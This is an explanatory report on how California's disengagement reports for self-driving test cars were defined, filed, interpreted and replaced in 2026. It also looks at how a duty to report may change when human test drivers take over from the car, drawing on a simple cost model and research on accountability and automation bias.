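# Intervention and disengagement reports and their effect on the people who supervise automated systems

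## Who supervises, who reports and who reads the report

People supervise many automated systems and can correct or stop them. Test drivers sit at the wheel of self-driving cars, operators watch over nuclear reactors that can also shut themselves down, and doctors read a computer's recommendation before deciding what to prescribe. In some of these jobs, a regulator or an employer wants a record of every time the person steps in. The best-known example is the disengagement report, which California introduced in 2014 for companies testing self-driving cars and dropped from the rules it adopted in 2026. Regulators collect such records to learn how well the machine works, but each entry also describes a person's decision, and people who know their decisions will be counted may start to decide differently. This can affect safety as well as the statistics, because the person who steps in is often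 the last safeguard.

### From a takeover to a published figure

A car in autonomous mode is driving down a city street when a cyclist ahead starts to weave. The person in the driver's seat is a test driver. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* (the text of the new rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles) defines her job as monitoring the road and the car and being able to take physical control at any time. She cannot tell whether the software has noticed the cyclist, so she takes the wheel. Nobody in the car can know whether the software would have slowed in time. Fortune (2016) gave an erratic cyclist and a car coming the wrong way down the road as examples of why test drivers step in.

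The event then has to be logged. *Developing IncidentUI* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020), which reports on a student project to build a new version of the logging software for the chip maker Nvidia, describes how this worked in the company's test cars. The driving program detects that the driver has taken control and sends a questionnaire to a screen in the car. The crew, normally a second person riding as co-pilot, enters the cause (such as a safety issue or the end of the drive), the car's position and how rough the ride felt. The car cannot return to autonomous mode until they submit the form. This procedure makes it hard to leave a takeover out of the log, but it also adds a little work to each one, and the recorded cause is still the crew's own account.

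Someone must then decide whether the event belongs in the official report. California's old definition, in the California Code of Regulations, covered detected failures of the technology and takeovers that "the safe operation of the vehicle" required. A takeover at the end of a shift therefore did not count, but the one for the weaving cyclist might. People who were not in the car often make this classification. They may know more than the driver did. According to Fortune, Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to find out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. They may also care more than the driver about the total number of events reported.

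The company, not the driver, files the report. California required each manufacturer with a testing permit to file one every year. The Robot Report noted that the state suspended the licence of one firm, Kaizr, in February 2021 because it had tested on public roads and submitted no report.

Readers use the figures in ways the regulator did not intend. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports give insight into what each permit holder is doing and "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Journalists have still used them to compare companies. Claims Journal (2020) named Waymo, Cruise and Zoox as the leaders in testing, by miles driven and by miles per disengagement, and put Zoox at about one disengagement every 1,700 miles and Apple at one every 118. It also called the data a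 selective snapshot, but the only standardized measure open to the American public, which left investors outside these companies with little else to go on.

The companies treated the disengagement rate as a score when it suited them. Waymo (2017) offered its latest California report as one indication of progress. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* gave the firm 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles for 2016, or about one every 5,100 miles. Cruise announced an average of one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles for 2020, but The Robot Report, which carried that figure, added that both Cruise and Waymo had called disengagement reports misleading. Public bodies also disagreed about the measure. In comments on the new draft rules, SFCTA (2025), San Francisco's county transportation authority, asked the state to include disengagement rates in its performance metrics,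 along with rates of collision, injury and death.

The driver who takes the wheel, the company that files the report and the public that judges it are different parties. A bad number hurts the company, but it affects the driver only if the company passes the pressure on through training, appraisal or instructions to wait longer. The Drive reported that Tesla managers told test drivers who took over when a situation became uncomfortable that they had done so too soon, and that the drivers felt pressure to let risky situations continue. A former engineer said the motive was data, because engineers can't see what the car was about to do if the driver steps in early. Public counts played no part. The episode is testimony that a company's wishes can influence when drivers intervene, but it leaves open whether a reporting duty has ever had that effect.

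Managers also have their own counts. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* drew on weekly figures that Uber kept for its test cars in Arizona. Walker Smith, an outside expert, took the figures as a sign that drivers regularly stepped in out of caution, even when no accident was imminent. A driver may care much more about a weekly figure that her manager sees than about an annual one on a government website.

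### Interventions, disengagements and crashes

Writers on this subject use several distinct terms loosely. An intervention is any act by which a supervisor, the person who watches the system, corrects, overrides or stops it. A takeover is an intervention in which the supervisor assumes direct control. Many interventions are not takeovers. A reactor operator who orders an emergency shutdown (a manual scram) stops the machine without taking over its work, and a remote assistant, who advises a driverless car from another location, normally doesn't steer it. An override is a decision to act against an automated recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite an on-screen warning.

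The term "disengagement" is used for vehicles and means the end of autonomous mode, which either the car or the driver can bring about. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which reviews earlier research on the California data, adds a third cause, planned tests in which engineers deliberately inject a fault. A takeover that the driver starts depends on her judgement, but we learn little about that judgement when the system detects its own failure and hands back control. Drivers seem to have started most disengagements in at least some of the data. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study that attributed 80% of disengagements to test drivers who felt uncomfortable with what the car was doing or took over as a precaution, because they did not trust it enough. If that share is close to typical, the number of disengagements depends heavily on how nervous the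 drivers were.

Many things besides an impending failure can make a driver uncomfortable enough to take the wheel. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, who were customers rather than employees on a test. They described cars steering into oncoming traffic, but also missing lane markings and other people's road rage. Some felt embarrassed by what the car was doing to the people around them.

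A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The weaving cyclist may have been one, with or without a takeover. Nvidia's crews could also record trouble that did not end in a takeover. The co-pilot pressed a green button on the dashboard and filled in a separate form, and the car stayed in autonomous mode. The software detects a takeover by itself, but someone has to decide to press the button.

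California required separate reports of crashes. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) quotes the rule as covering "every collision involving one of their vehicles". The two kinds of report hardly overlapped in 2016, when none of the 2,578 disengagements that IEEE Spectrum counted resulted in an accident. The magazine still called them "failures", including those in which a driver had only suspected a problem. A successful intervention leaves only an entry in the company's own log, without the damage a crash causes or the independent witness it often has. Interventions can therefore disappear from the record much more easily than serious crashes, and regulators have less evidence to check the reports against.

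### The needless takeover and the missed one

A supervisor can make the mistake of taking over when the car would have managed, or of failing to take over when it would not have. A needless takeover usually does little harm beyond losing some test data and perhaps frightening the driver behind, while a missed one can kill. Yet only the needless takeover appears in a report of interventions, where it looks much like the justified ones. A missed intervention produces no entry because nobody did anything, and if the car's mistake happens to hurt no one, there will be no crash report either.

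The arithmetic is simple enough to set out. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay on road testing, treats the car and its driver as one combined system, which fails when the car makes an error and the driver also fails to catch it. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

rate of uncaught errors = rate of car errors × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose a car makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a million miles. An alert driver catches 995 of them, misses 5, and takes over another 2,000 times unnecessarily, so the report shows 2,995 takeovers. If she becomes less alert, she catches 980, misses 20, and takes over unnecessarily only 1,000 times. The report then shows 1,980 takeovers, a third fewer, although the car is the same and she misses four times as many errors. Anyone who ranks companies by this number will conclude that the car has improved.

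Real drivers complicate the multiplication because their attention varies. The essay points out that they may helpfully pay more attention in the complex places where the car is most likely to err, but that they also grow complacent as the car improves. Complacency is the bigger problem for a reader of the reports, because it lowers the number of interventions at the same time as real progress does.

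The California regulator eventually made a similar complaint. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains why the agency removed disengagement reporting, says that the data it collects should reflect actual performance and not "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". A count of takeovers does mix these together, but this objection addresses only needless takeovers. Removing them from the count would still not show the cases where a supervisor should have taken over but didn't.

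### Three ways a duty to report can alter the count

Suppose a company's drivers learn how much the published number matters, and the number then falls. The drivers may be taking over later or less often. They may be driving as before, while some of their takeovers go unlogged. Or the log may be complete, but someone in the office may have decided that more of the entries fall outside the legal definition.

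Supervision has changed only if the drivers act differently. A takeover protects the cyclist equally well whether or not the driver logs it or an engineer later classifies it as reportable. But when reportable events are missing, the reports are less complete, and engineers and regulators lose whatever they might have learned from those events. That loss matters, but it calls for different remedies from those for a driver who waits half a second too long. Automatic detection like Nvidia's makes a takeover hard to hide, but it does not affect how long the driver waits or what the office does with the entry. Cruise's use of the word "reportable" also leaves unclear how many other takeovers its drivers made in 2020.

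A duty to report may lead a driver to take over later or earlier, depending on what she thinks she will have to answer for. If she expects trouble over a near miss, she may take the wheel earlier to avoid one, which would increase the number of takeovers.

The count of disengagements can also fall for reasons unrelated to reporting. The software may have improved, or the company may have moved its cars to easier roads. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, warn that the rate may also fall because drivers have come to trust the vehicle more, even if the system hasn't changed. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* makes a similar point about reaction times, which should lengthen as test operators become comfortable with the car. Anyone who wants to blame a reporting duty for delayed takeovers has to rule out growing trust first.

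The timing data are of little help. Some of the early California reports gave a reaction time for disengagements, but the state defined it as the time between the car alerting the driver to a failure and the driver having manual control. When a driver takes over on her own suspicion, there is no alert, so there is no reaction time to measure. A wish to keep the number of disengagements down would affect these takeovers most.

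Few studies directly measure how a reporting duty affects supervisors. A good one would observe the same drivers on the same roads, tell them only some of the time that their takeovers would go into a report, and record when they acted and what they missed. Existing research mostly covers other questions. Chu and colleagues (2023) studied safety drivers (another name for test drivers) at length, focusing on their work practices, how they understand and work with the technology, and the difficulties of the job. Analyses of the California reports start from the filed count, which already reflects decisions by the driver, the crew and the office. Much of the concern about disengagement rates is therefore an argument from incentives. The argument is plausible, but the filed totals can't show how often drivers have held back from taking over because of those incentives.

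## Which takeovers count: California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

The meaning of a company's disengagement total depends on which takeovers it had to report. California defined these takeovers, and the companies testing there interpreted the definition in very different ways. The state adopted a new definition in 2026, but companies still have considerable discretion over which takeovers to report.

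### The old rule

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, section 227.50 of the motor vehicle rules in the California Code of Regulations, applied to every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, with or without a driver on board. A company had to keep data from the day it received its permit and file one report a year, by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. Its first report ran from the date of its permit to 30 November of the following year, so it could cover almost two years.

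For each disengagement, the company gave the kind of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It also had to describe what had happened in language a non-technical person could understand. It listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. It did not have to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover, or state how many other takeovers it had left out.

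A disengagement was reportable if autonomous mode ended when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", or if safe operation required the test driver to switch off autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control". For cars without a driver, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

The second test, whether safety required the takeover, is hard to apply because the regulation left two readings open and did not specify who should choose between them. When a test driver takes the wheel because a cyclist is weaving ahead, the takeover meets the test if it is judged by what she could reasonably believe at that moment. Under the other reading, which depends on what would have happened without the takeover, somebody has to work out afterwards whether the car would have slowed down.

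The DMV's one hint about which takeovers to leave out appears in Waymo's (2016) report to the agency, which quotes the DMV's explanation that the definition was meant to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". The DMV therefore intended from the start that companies would leave some takeovers out of their reports, but the companies had to decide which ones.

### How Waymo arrived at 124

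Waymo, which had just become a separate company after years as Google's self-driving project, explained how it chose which disengagements to report. Its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, which came to "many thousands" of disengagements a year. It regarded the vast majority of these as routine and unrelated to safety, and it reported 124 for 2016. Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and they also did so to make the ride more comfortable or to help traffic flow. The car's computer also often handed back control for reasons that Waymo did not class as failures.

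Each time a driver took over, the system recorded the events leading up to it and flagged them for review, and the driver added comments. The simulator replays described above also predicted how nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians would have moved. Engineers could run thousands of variations with slightly different speeds, angles and timings. They used the results to judge which events had "safety significance". Waymo did not explain how it used that judgement to decide which events to report.

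Simulating variations of an event can show that a harmless outcome depended on luck, which is hard for a driver to judge after seeing the event once. But the result depends on a simulator that the company built itself. If its engineers have misunderstood how cyclists behave, the simulated cyclist may get out of the way when a real one would not. Nobody outside the company could repeat the simulations from the report.

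Small changes in which disengagements Waymo counted could also have changed the published number a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that "many thousands" meant only 3,000. The report would then have contained about 4% of the year's disengagements. If the engineers had included one in a hundred of the excluded events, the reported total would have risen by almost a quarter.

Waymo's main claim that year was that its rate of reportable disengagements had fallen by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. Nearly all of the improvement came from cases in which the car detected a failure and signaled the driver to take over, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. Cases in which safety required the driver to take control fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo gave a broken wire and odd sensor readings as examples of detected failures, and fewer of those would be real progress. But the company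 also set the thresholds for these alarms, conservatively by its own account, and looser thresholds would also have lowered the rate.

The number of counted disengagements that depended on drivers' judgement didn't fall. Multiplying the rates by the miles gives roughly 70 in the earlier period and 80 in 2016, when the cars drove 50% farther. Waymo wrote that its aim in testing was to collect data safely, not to minimise disengagements. If its drivers worked on that basis, they had no reason to delay taking over, and any pressure to keep the published number low would have fallen on the engineers who sorted the events.

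### Other readings of the same words

Apple and Cruise reportedly used the same latitude, though the evidence is thinner than Waymo's written account of its method. Apple switched to reporting only what it called "important" disengagements, a word that does not appear in the regulation. When a company changes its definition this way, its earlier and later figures can't be compared, even if its drivers behave exactly as before. Cruise is said to have left out a takeover at a red light. The driver did step in, so the case is not evidence that drivers waited, but it is unclear how a company could conclude that safe operation had not required that takeover.

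Other companies erred in the opposite direction. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US transportation department, summarised an earlier analysis of the reports from September 2014 to November 2018. Companies had reported 159,840 disengagements, but about 147,000 came from two companies that described every disengagement started by a person only as "operator takeover". The researchers discarded these and, after further exclusions, had 5,731 left to study. Any statewide average for the period, such as the 4.35 disengagements per hundred miles from the raw totals, therefore mostly reflects how two companies filled in the form.

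### Four factors in one number

The ways in which a count can change fit into one line of arithmetic:

reported count = hazards met × share taken over × share logged × share classified as reportable

"Hazards met" are the situations in which a driver should step in. The driver determines the second factor, the crew and the car's logging software determine the third, and the office determines the fourth. A published total is the product of these factors and doesn't show the size of each one.

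Suppose a company's cars meet 1,000 hazards in a year. Drivers take over in 80% of them, 90% of those takeovers are logged, and the office classifies half of the logged ones as reportable. The company then reports 360 takeovers. Each of the changes below cuts that figure to 180.

| What changes | Hazards met | Takeovers | Logged | Reported | Hazards without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 800 | 720 | 360 | 200 |
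| Drivers take over half as often | 1,000 | 400 | 360 | 180 | 600 |
| Half as many takeovers reach the log | 1,000 | 800 | 360 | 180 | 200 |
| The office classifies half as many as reportable | 1,000 | 800 | 720 | 180 | 200 |
| Better software halves the hazards | 500 | 400 | 360 | 180 | 100 |

The "Reported" column alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred. The number of uncorrected hazards triples when drivers take over half as often, and halves when the software improves.

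Precautionary takeovers, those made when there was no real hazard, also add to the reported total. The same drivers might take over another 2,000 times out of caution. If 90% of these takeovers are logged and the office classifies a tenth of the logged ones as reportable, the total rises by 180, from 360 to 540. A company that then excludes all the precautionary cases will report a third fewer disengagements than before. It may be right to do so under the definition, but its cars will appear to have improved.

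If companies had also reported the total number of takeovers they logged, readers could have seen what share each company classified as reportable and whether that share was shrinking. The closest Waymo's 2016 report came to giving this total was the phrase "many thousands."

### The last annual figures

The final full set of reports covered December 2024 to November 2025, when test vehicles drove more than nine million miles on California's public roads, according to the state's DMV. Waymo reported 174 disengagements in about 3.35 million miles, Zoox 20 in 1.21 million and Nuro 244 in 157,561. Waymo therefore averaged about one disengagement every 19,000 miles, Zoox one every 60,500 and Nuro one every 646.

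Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so chance could have moved its figure a good deal. If disengagements occur independently and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the usual 95% confidence interval around a count of 20 runs from 12.2 to 30.9. Over 1.21 million miles, that is one disengagement every 39,000 to 99,000 miles. The same calculation for Waymo gives one every 17,000 to 22,000 miles. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

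That doesn't show that Zoox's cars are three times as good, because the interval accounts only for chance. If the share of takeovers that Zoox classified as reportable was a third of Waymo's, the two companies' drivers could have been taking over at almost the same rate. Zoox's change over time is also hard to interpret. It had about one disengagement every 1,700 miles in the reports that journalists compared in 2020, and any of the four factors could have contributed to the change since then.

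The companies also tested in different conditions. The reports named the type of road but not how difficult the traffic was, so a quiet suburban street and a crowded downtown one both count as a "street". Some of the miles were also driven without a test driver. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, put driverless testing at 4.192 million miles, nearly half the total. Those miles cannot include a takeover by a test driver, so a company that does more of its testing without drivers may report fewer disengagements for that reason alone.

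By then the reports also left out most of the largest company's driving, because California did not require them for cars running under a deployment permit, the kind needed for commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, or about 22 million a year on average. Its 3.35 million test miles are a small part of that.

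The written descriptions might have made up for some of these weaknesses if companies had written more of them individually. Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, the 6,584 entries for 2023 contained 312 different descriptions, because each company tended to reuse its own templates. The DMV had supplied no standard list of causes. For 2016, Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 cases to a "software discrepancy", which gives almost no information about what the car did.

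Khan and colleagues also found that human drivers had started an average of 86% of the disengagements in those two years, some of them out of "an abundance of caution". The share in the 5,731 cases from the earlier period was 75%. Some precautionary takeovers were evidently counted despite the definition, but the researchers could not establish how many because they had to rely on what the companies had written. They sorted the companies' descriptions into categories such as faulty prediction and faulty planning, but warned that these generally describe what the software did badly and not why.

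### The case for publishing them

The reports had defenders from the beginning, whose arguments did not always depend on the rates. When the first reports appeared, Google cited its improvement from one technology failure every 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. Consumer Watchdog, a non-profit group, used the same Google report to argue that self-driving cars still needed a licensed driver, which the DMV was then proposing to require. John Simpson, one of the group's directors, asked how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel or brakes when its own tests showed the technology failing and handing control back to the driver.

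Simpson also drew on the reports' descriptions of disengagements. In remarks carried by Collision Repair Magazine, he pointed out that Bosch had reported failures to detect traffic lights and that Google's system had disengaged 13 times because of the weather. He argued that these were everyday driving conditions. This is a sounder use of the reports than ranking companies, because even incomplete reports can establish that a fault exists, though not that it is rare.

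The magazine's figures from the same reports show how little one could conclude from the rates. Mercedes-Benz had 1,031 disengagements in 1,738 miles, more than one every two miles, while Google had 341 in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244. Tesla claimed to have had none but did not say how far it had driven.

Others wanted to improve the reports. When California was preparing its rules for testing without a driver, a commenter urged the California DMV to give companies more direction so that their reports of disengagements and crashes would be more specific and consistent. Khan and colleagues later offered their categories of causes as a template for the same purpose. In the latest round of comments, San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted the state to keep disengagement rates among its measures.

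### Why California dropped them

The DMV did not originally plan to abolish the reports, and the draft it published in April 2025 still had a section on disengagements. The concept that would replace them, a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", was also in the draft, but in the part on commercial deployment. The phrase comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that the department was aligning its terms with SAE's. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens.

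Manufacturers, local transport agencies, and consumer and privacy advocates attended a public hearing in June 2025. In December the DMV published a modified text that replaced disengagement reports for test vehicles with reports of system failures. The *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes the idea to commenters who wanted to avoid a burdensome "overreporting" of routine events. According to the DMV's final explanation, the main objection came from the industry. Companies had told the agency that disengagements, system failures and stranded vehicles all describe similar situations, in which the automated system stops driving, and that disengagements are the least connected with safety because they often happen for discretionary or routine reasons. The agency accepted this and concluded that the old reports had given no "meaningful safety insights".

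The same document says the old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That is hard to reconcile with the text of section 227.50, or with the DMV's earlier explanation that the definition was meant to exclude routine disengagements. The description better fits what some companies did, since two of them filed about 147,000 entries between them. But if over-reporting was the problem, the DMV could also have enforced its definition or given the clearer instructions that commenters had asked for.

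The industry's claim that the three measures overlap is also weaker than it sounds. The automated system stops driving without the driver intervening when the car breaks down in a traffic lane or the software detects a fault it can't handle. But when a driver takes the wheel because of a cyclist, the system may still be driving without having detected a problem, and that may be what worries her.

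The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect at once and others later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The duty to report system failures begins 120 days after the effective date, which would be 26 August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of approval.

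### What companies report now

Under the California DMV's final text, a company testing with drivers must report each case in which a test driver took over "in response to" a system failure. It must report monthly instead of yearly and give the date, time and location, with latitude and longitude to four decimal places (about ten metres). It must also choose the cause from a list and explain it in plain language. If there were no failures in a month, it must report that too. The DMV can ask for more information about a reported failure, including camera footage and sensor records from the 30 seconds before it. These requirements make an individual entry much easier to check, for instance against a bystander's video, than the old annual summaries were.

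Two new measures depend less on anyone's judgement. Under one, companies must report hard braking in autonomous mode on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. A computer can find these events in the driving record without anyone having to judge why they happened. The measure excludes a sudden stop for a cyclist on a street with a 25 mph limit. It also excludes hard braking by a test driver who has taken over, because the car is then no longer in autonomous mode.

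The other measure, immobilisation, applies to cars running without a driver. A company must report a car that stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The company must also state how long the car stood there and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV had until now learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. A remote assistant who gets the car moving again with advice alone has not driven it, so such help appears to fall outside the definition.

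### From "requires" to "failure"

The new definition should give drivers less reason to hold back from taking over. A purely precautionary takeover in a car that is working properly no longer adds to the official count under any reading of the rule, so companies can encourage drivers to take over as often as they like.

The driver rarely knows at the time, though, whether the car is working properly. Often only the car's records, which the company holds, will show whether she was responding to a failure. Whether a takeover counts used to depend on the word "requires" and now depends on the word "failure". The DMV defines a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from "reliably performing" its share of the driving "on a sustained basis", and it includes cases of degraded performance. A dead sensor qualifies. But if every component works as designed and the software misjudges for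 one second where a cyclist will go, then corrects itself, one engineer could call that a malfunction and another a limitation of the design.

Many entries could depend on this. In the reports that Khan and colleagues studied, wrong predictions about other road users and similar errors accounted for about 24% of disengagements with a known cause, and poor planning of the car's movements for another 21%. A company that counted only broken equipment as a malfunction might leave out most of these. The text offers some support for a broader reading, because the DMV's list of underlying causes includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which is a breakdown in the car. But the DMV has not stated outright that a mistaken prediction is a failure.

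The new rule restricts the sorting that Waymo described in 2016. Companies must report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how an event would have ended, so they can't omit a failure just because the simulated car missed the cyclist. They could still use a replay to argue that the software had seen the cyclist and was about to brake, and that there had therefore been no failure.

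The stakes for companies may even have risen. A company that wants to offer commercial service, or to expand its driverless testing to new areas or higher speeds, must now report its system failures from the previous year with its application. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also impose smaller penalties, such as reducing a fleet or its hours. A regulator should use safety data in such decisions, but doing so gives companies a reason to interpret "failure" narrowly.

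The DMV has clarified that the new rule covers a malfunction during testing only if the test driver takes over in response. If she notices the car drifting and takes the wheel at once, the company may have to report a failure, but it has nothing to report under this heading if she waits and the car recovers. A company could therefore still keep its count low by having drivers wait, as it could under the old rule.

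## How a duty to report can move the moment of takeover

A driver who suspects that the car is about to make a mistake can take over now and accept a small, certain loss, or wait and risk a much larger one a few seconds later. A duty to report can add to either loss. A simple model of her choice shows when such a duty would make her wait, and for how long. All the numbers in the model are illustrative.

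### The takeover threshold

Taking over costs the supervisor something even when nobody wants a report, because it interrupts the drive and may spoil a test. Call this cost c. A duty to report adds a reporting cost, r, which covers the time spent on the form and any blame or loss of standing that follows. If she does nothing, the system fails with probability p. She then bears a harm L, which might include her own injuries, her conscience and her job, and a further penalty m if someone records that she should have stepped in. Taking over is the cheaper choice when

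c + r < p × (L + m)

The takeover threshold, p*, is the probability of failure at which the two sides are equal:

p* = (c + r) / (L + m)

Suppose that c is 1 and L is 100. Without reporting, r and m are zero and she takes over once the risk reaches 1%. If each report adds a burden of r = 4, her threshold rises to 5%. If she also faces a penalty of m = 400 for a missed intervention, the threshold falls back to 5/500, or 1%.

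A higher threshold means a later takeover, because the risk usually grows as a hazard develops. If the risk she perceives doubles every half second, it takes about 1.2 seconds to rise from 1% to 5%. At 30 mph, the car travels about 16 metres in that time. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops from that speed in about 13 metres, so the delay could use up all the distance she had to stop in.

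Other takeovers would not happen at all. If the risk of failure peaks at 3% and then subsides, a driver who takes over at 1% will intervene, but one who waits for 5% will not. In 1,000 such situations, the second driver avoids 1,000 reports and lets about 30 failures happen. In the other 970, waiting will seem to have been the right decision.

The delay depends on how large r is compared with c. If r is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 1.1% and the driver acts less than a tenth of a second later. A short form like the one in Nvidia's test cars would therefore probably delay takeovers very little by itself, while a manager who complains about every takeover could delay them much more. How large r is for real supervisors remains an open question.

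The threshold without reporting is not necessarily the right one either. L includes only the harm that falls on the supervisor, and most of the harm from hitting a cyclist falls on the cyclist. If the total harm is 1,000, the best threshold for everyone together is 0.1%, so a driver who waits for 1% already takes over too late. A duty to report makes her wait even longer. A supervisor may instead step in too readily when intervening is easy for her but expensive for everyone else, as when an operator shuts down a power plant. A duty to report could in principle correct that.

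The model assumes that a takeover always works and that the supervisor estimates p well. In practice, a late takeover is more likely to fail, so a delay of 1.2 seconds does more harm than the model implies. The supervisor may also misjudge p. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher describes finding that people who had come to rely on an AI system became worse at noticing even its obvious errors. A driver who relies on the car in this way will underestimate p and take over late, even if reporting has no downside for her.

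### Whether drivers weigh costs in the time they have

The model also assumes that supervisors weigh consequences at all, which may seem unlikely when a cyclist is a few metres ahead. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in a driving simulator in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*. They first asked 315 people to rate what they would gain or lose by following or ignoring a car's suggestion when choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They then calculated the value of each choice by averaging over the cases where the car was right and where it was wrong, weighted by how often it was right. Two groups of 54 people made the choices in the simulator, one with the car's accuracy varied and the other with the time to decide varied.

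When people had more than about 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the best available by this measure. With less time, they tended to avoid the collision whatever the car suggested. Zhang and colleagues did not vary whether anyone had to answer for a takeover, and their drivers were responding to a suggestion from the car, whereas a test driver may act only on her own suspicion. Still, the result suggests that the burden of reporting would most influence takeovers that leave time for thought, including many precautionary ones. In a sudden emergency, the driver may have no time to think about the report, but it could still affect her indirectly if months of criticism for early takeovers had taught her to wait longer before taking the wheel.

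### When having to answer makes people watch more closely

Supervisors who know they will have to answer for the result may pay more attention and notice trouble sooner, an effect the model has so far left out by holding attention fixed. If a driver normally takes two seconds to notice a cyclist weaving, and the prospect of explaining herself cuts this to one, she regains one of the 1.2 seconds she lost through the higher threshold.

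Most of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. People miss problems that the aid doesn't announce (omission errors) and follow its wrong instructions despite having better information (commission errors). In *Automation*, Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events on their instruments but failed to announce six out of 100. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not.

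Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission and commission errors. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to try giving the responsibility back to them. In a further experiment with 144 students, crews of two made as many errors as people working alone, which is discouraging for test cars that carry a co-pilot. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reduce errors either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors, which are the closer parallel to a missed takeover.

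Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability directly with the same kind of flight task. They compared students who expected to account for their performance with students who did not, and varied what the accountable students had to answer for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. A duty to report takeovers is narrower than either of these, because it doesn't cover the times when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

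Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a benefit of accountability in a simulated combat task. In the study, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

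The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots in airline-style cockpit scenarios and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this does not show that the feeling made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots may also have already felt answerable because of their profession, so the experiment could add little. Test drivers are also employees with a safety role, so the pilots may be a better guide to their behaviour than the students are.

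In the student experiments, the researcher was present as a figure of authority. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether accountability would work without one. He had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner, telling half to expect an interview and the other half that he was collecting no data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner and in the scores of both players, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins called the results inconclusive and noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for a driver who supervises a car every working day.

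### Who is asking, and what they want to hear

Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability helps most when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached the decision. In the interview, Tetlock added that people should respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

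Disengagement counts meet few of these conditions. A test driver knows before she acts that someone may review the takeover, but she can also guess that the company would like a lower count. People who know what their audience wants may find it easiest to supply it. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead them to stress information that their own group found acceptable over the most accurate information. In *The social context of accountability*, a study of 191 people rating others' job performance, those who answered to a supervisor whose opinion they knew were less accurate on one measure. Neither study involved automation, but a driver whose manager prefers fewer takeovers is in a similar position.

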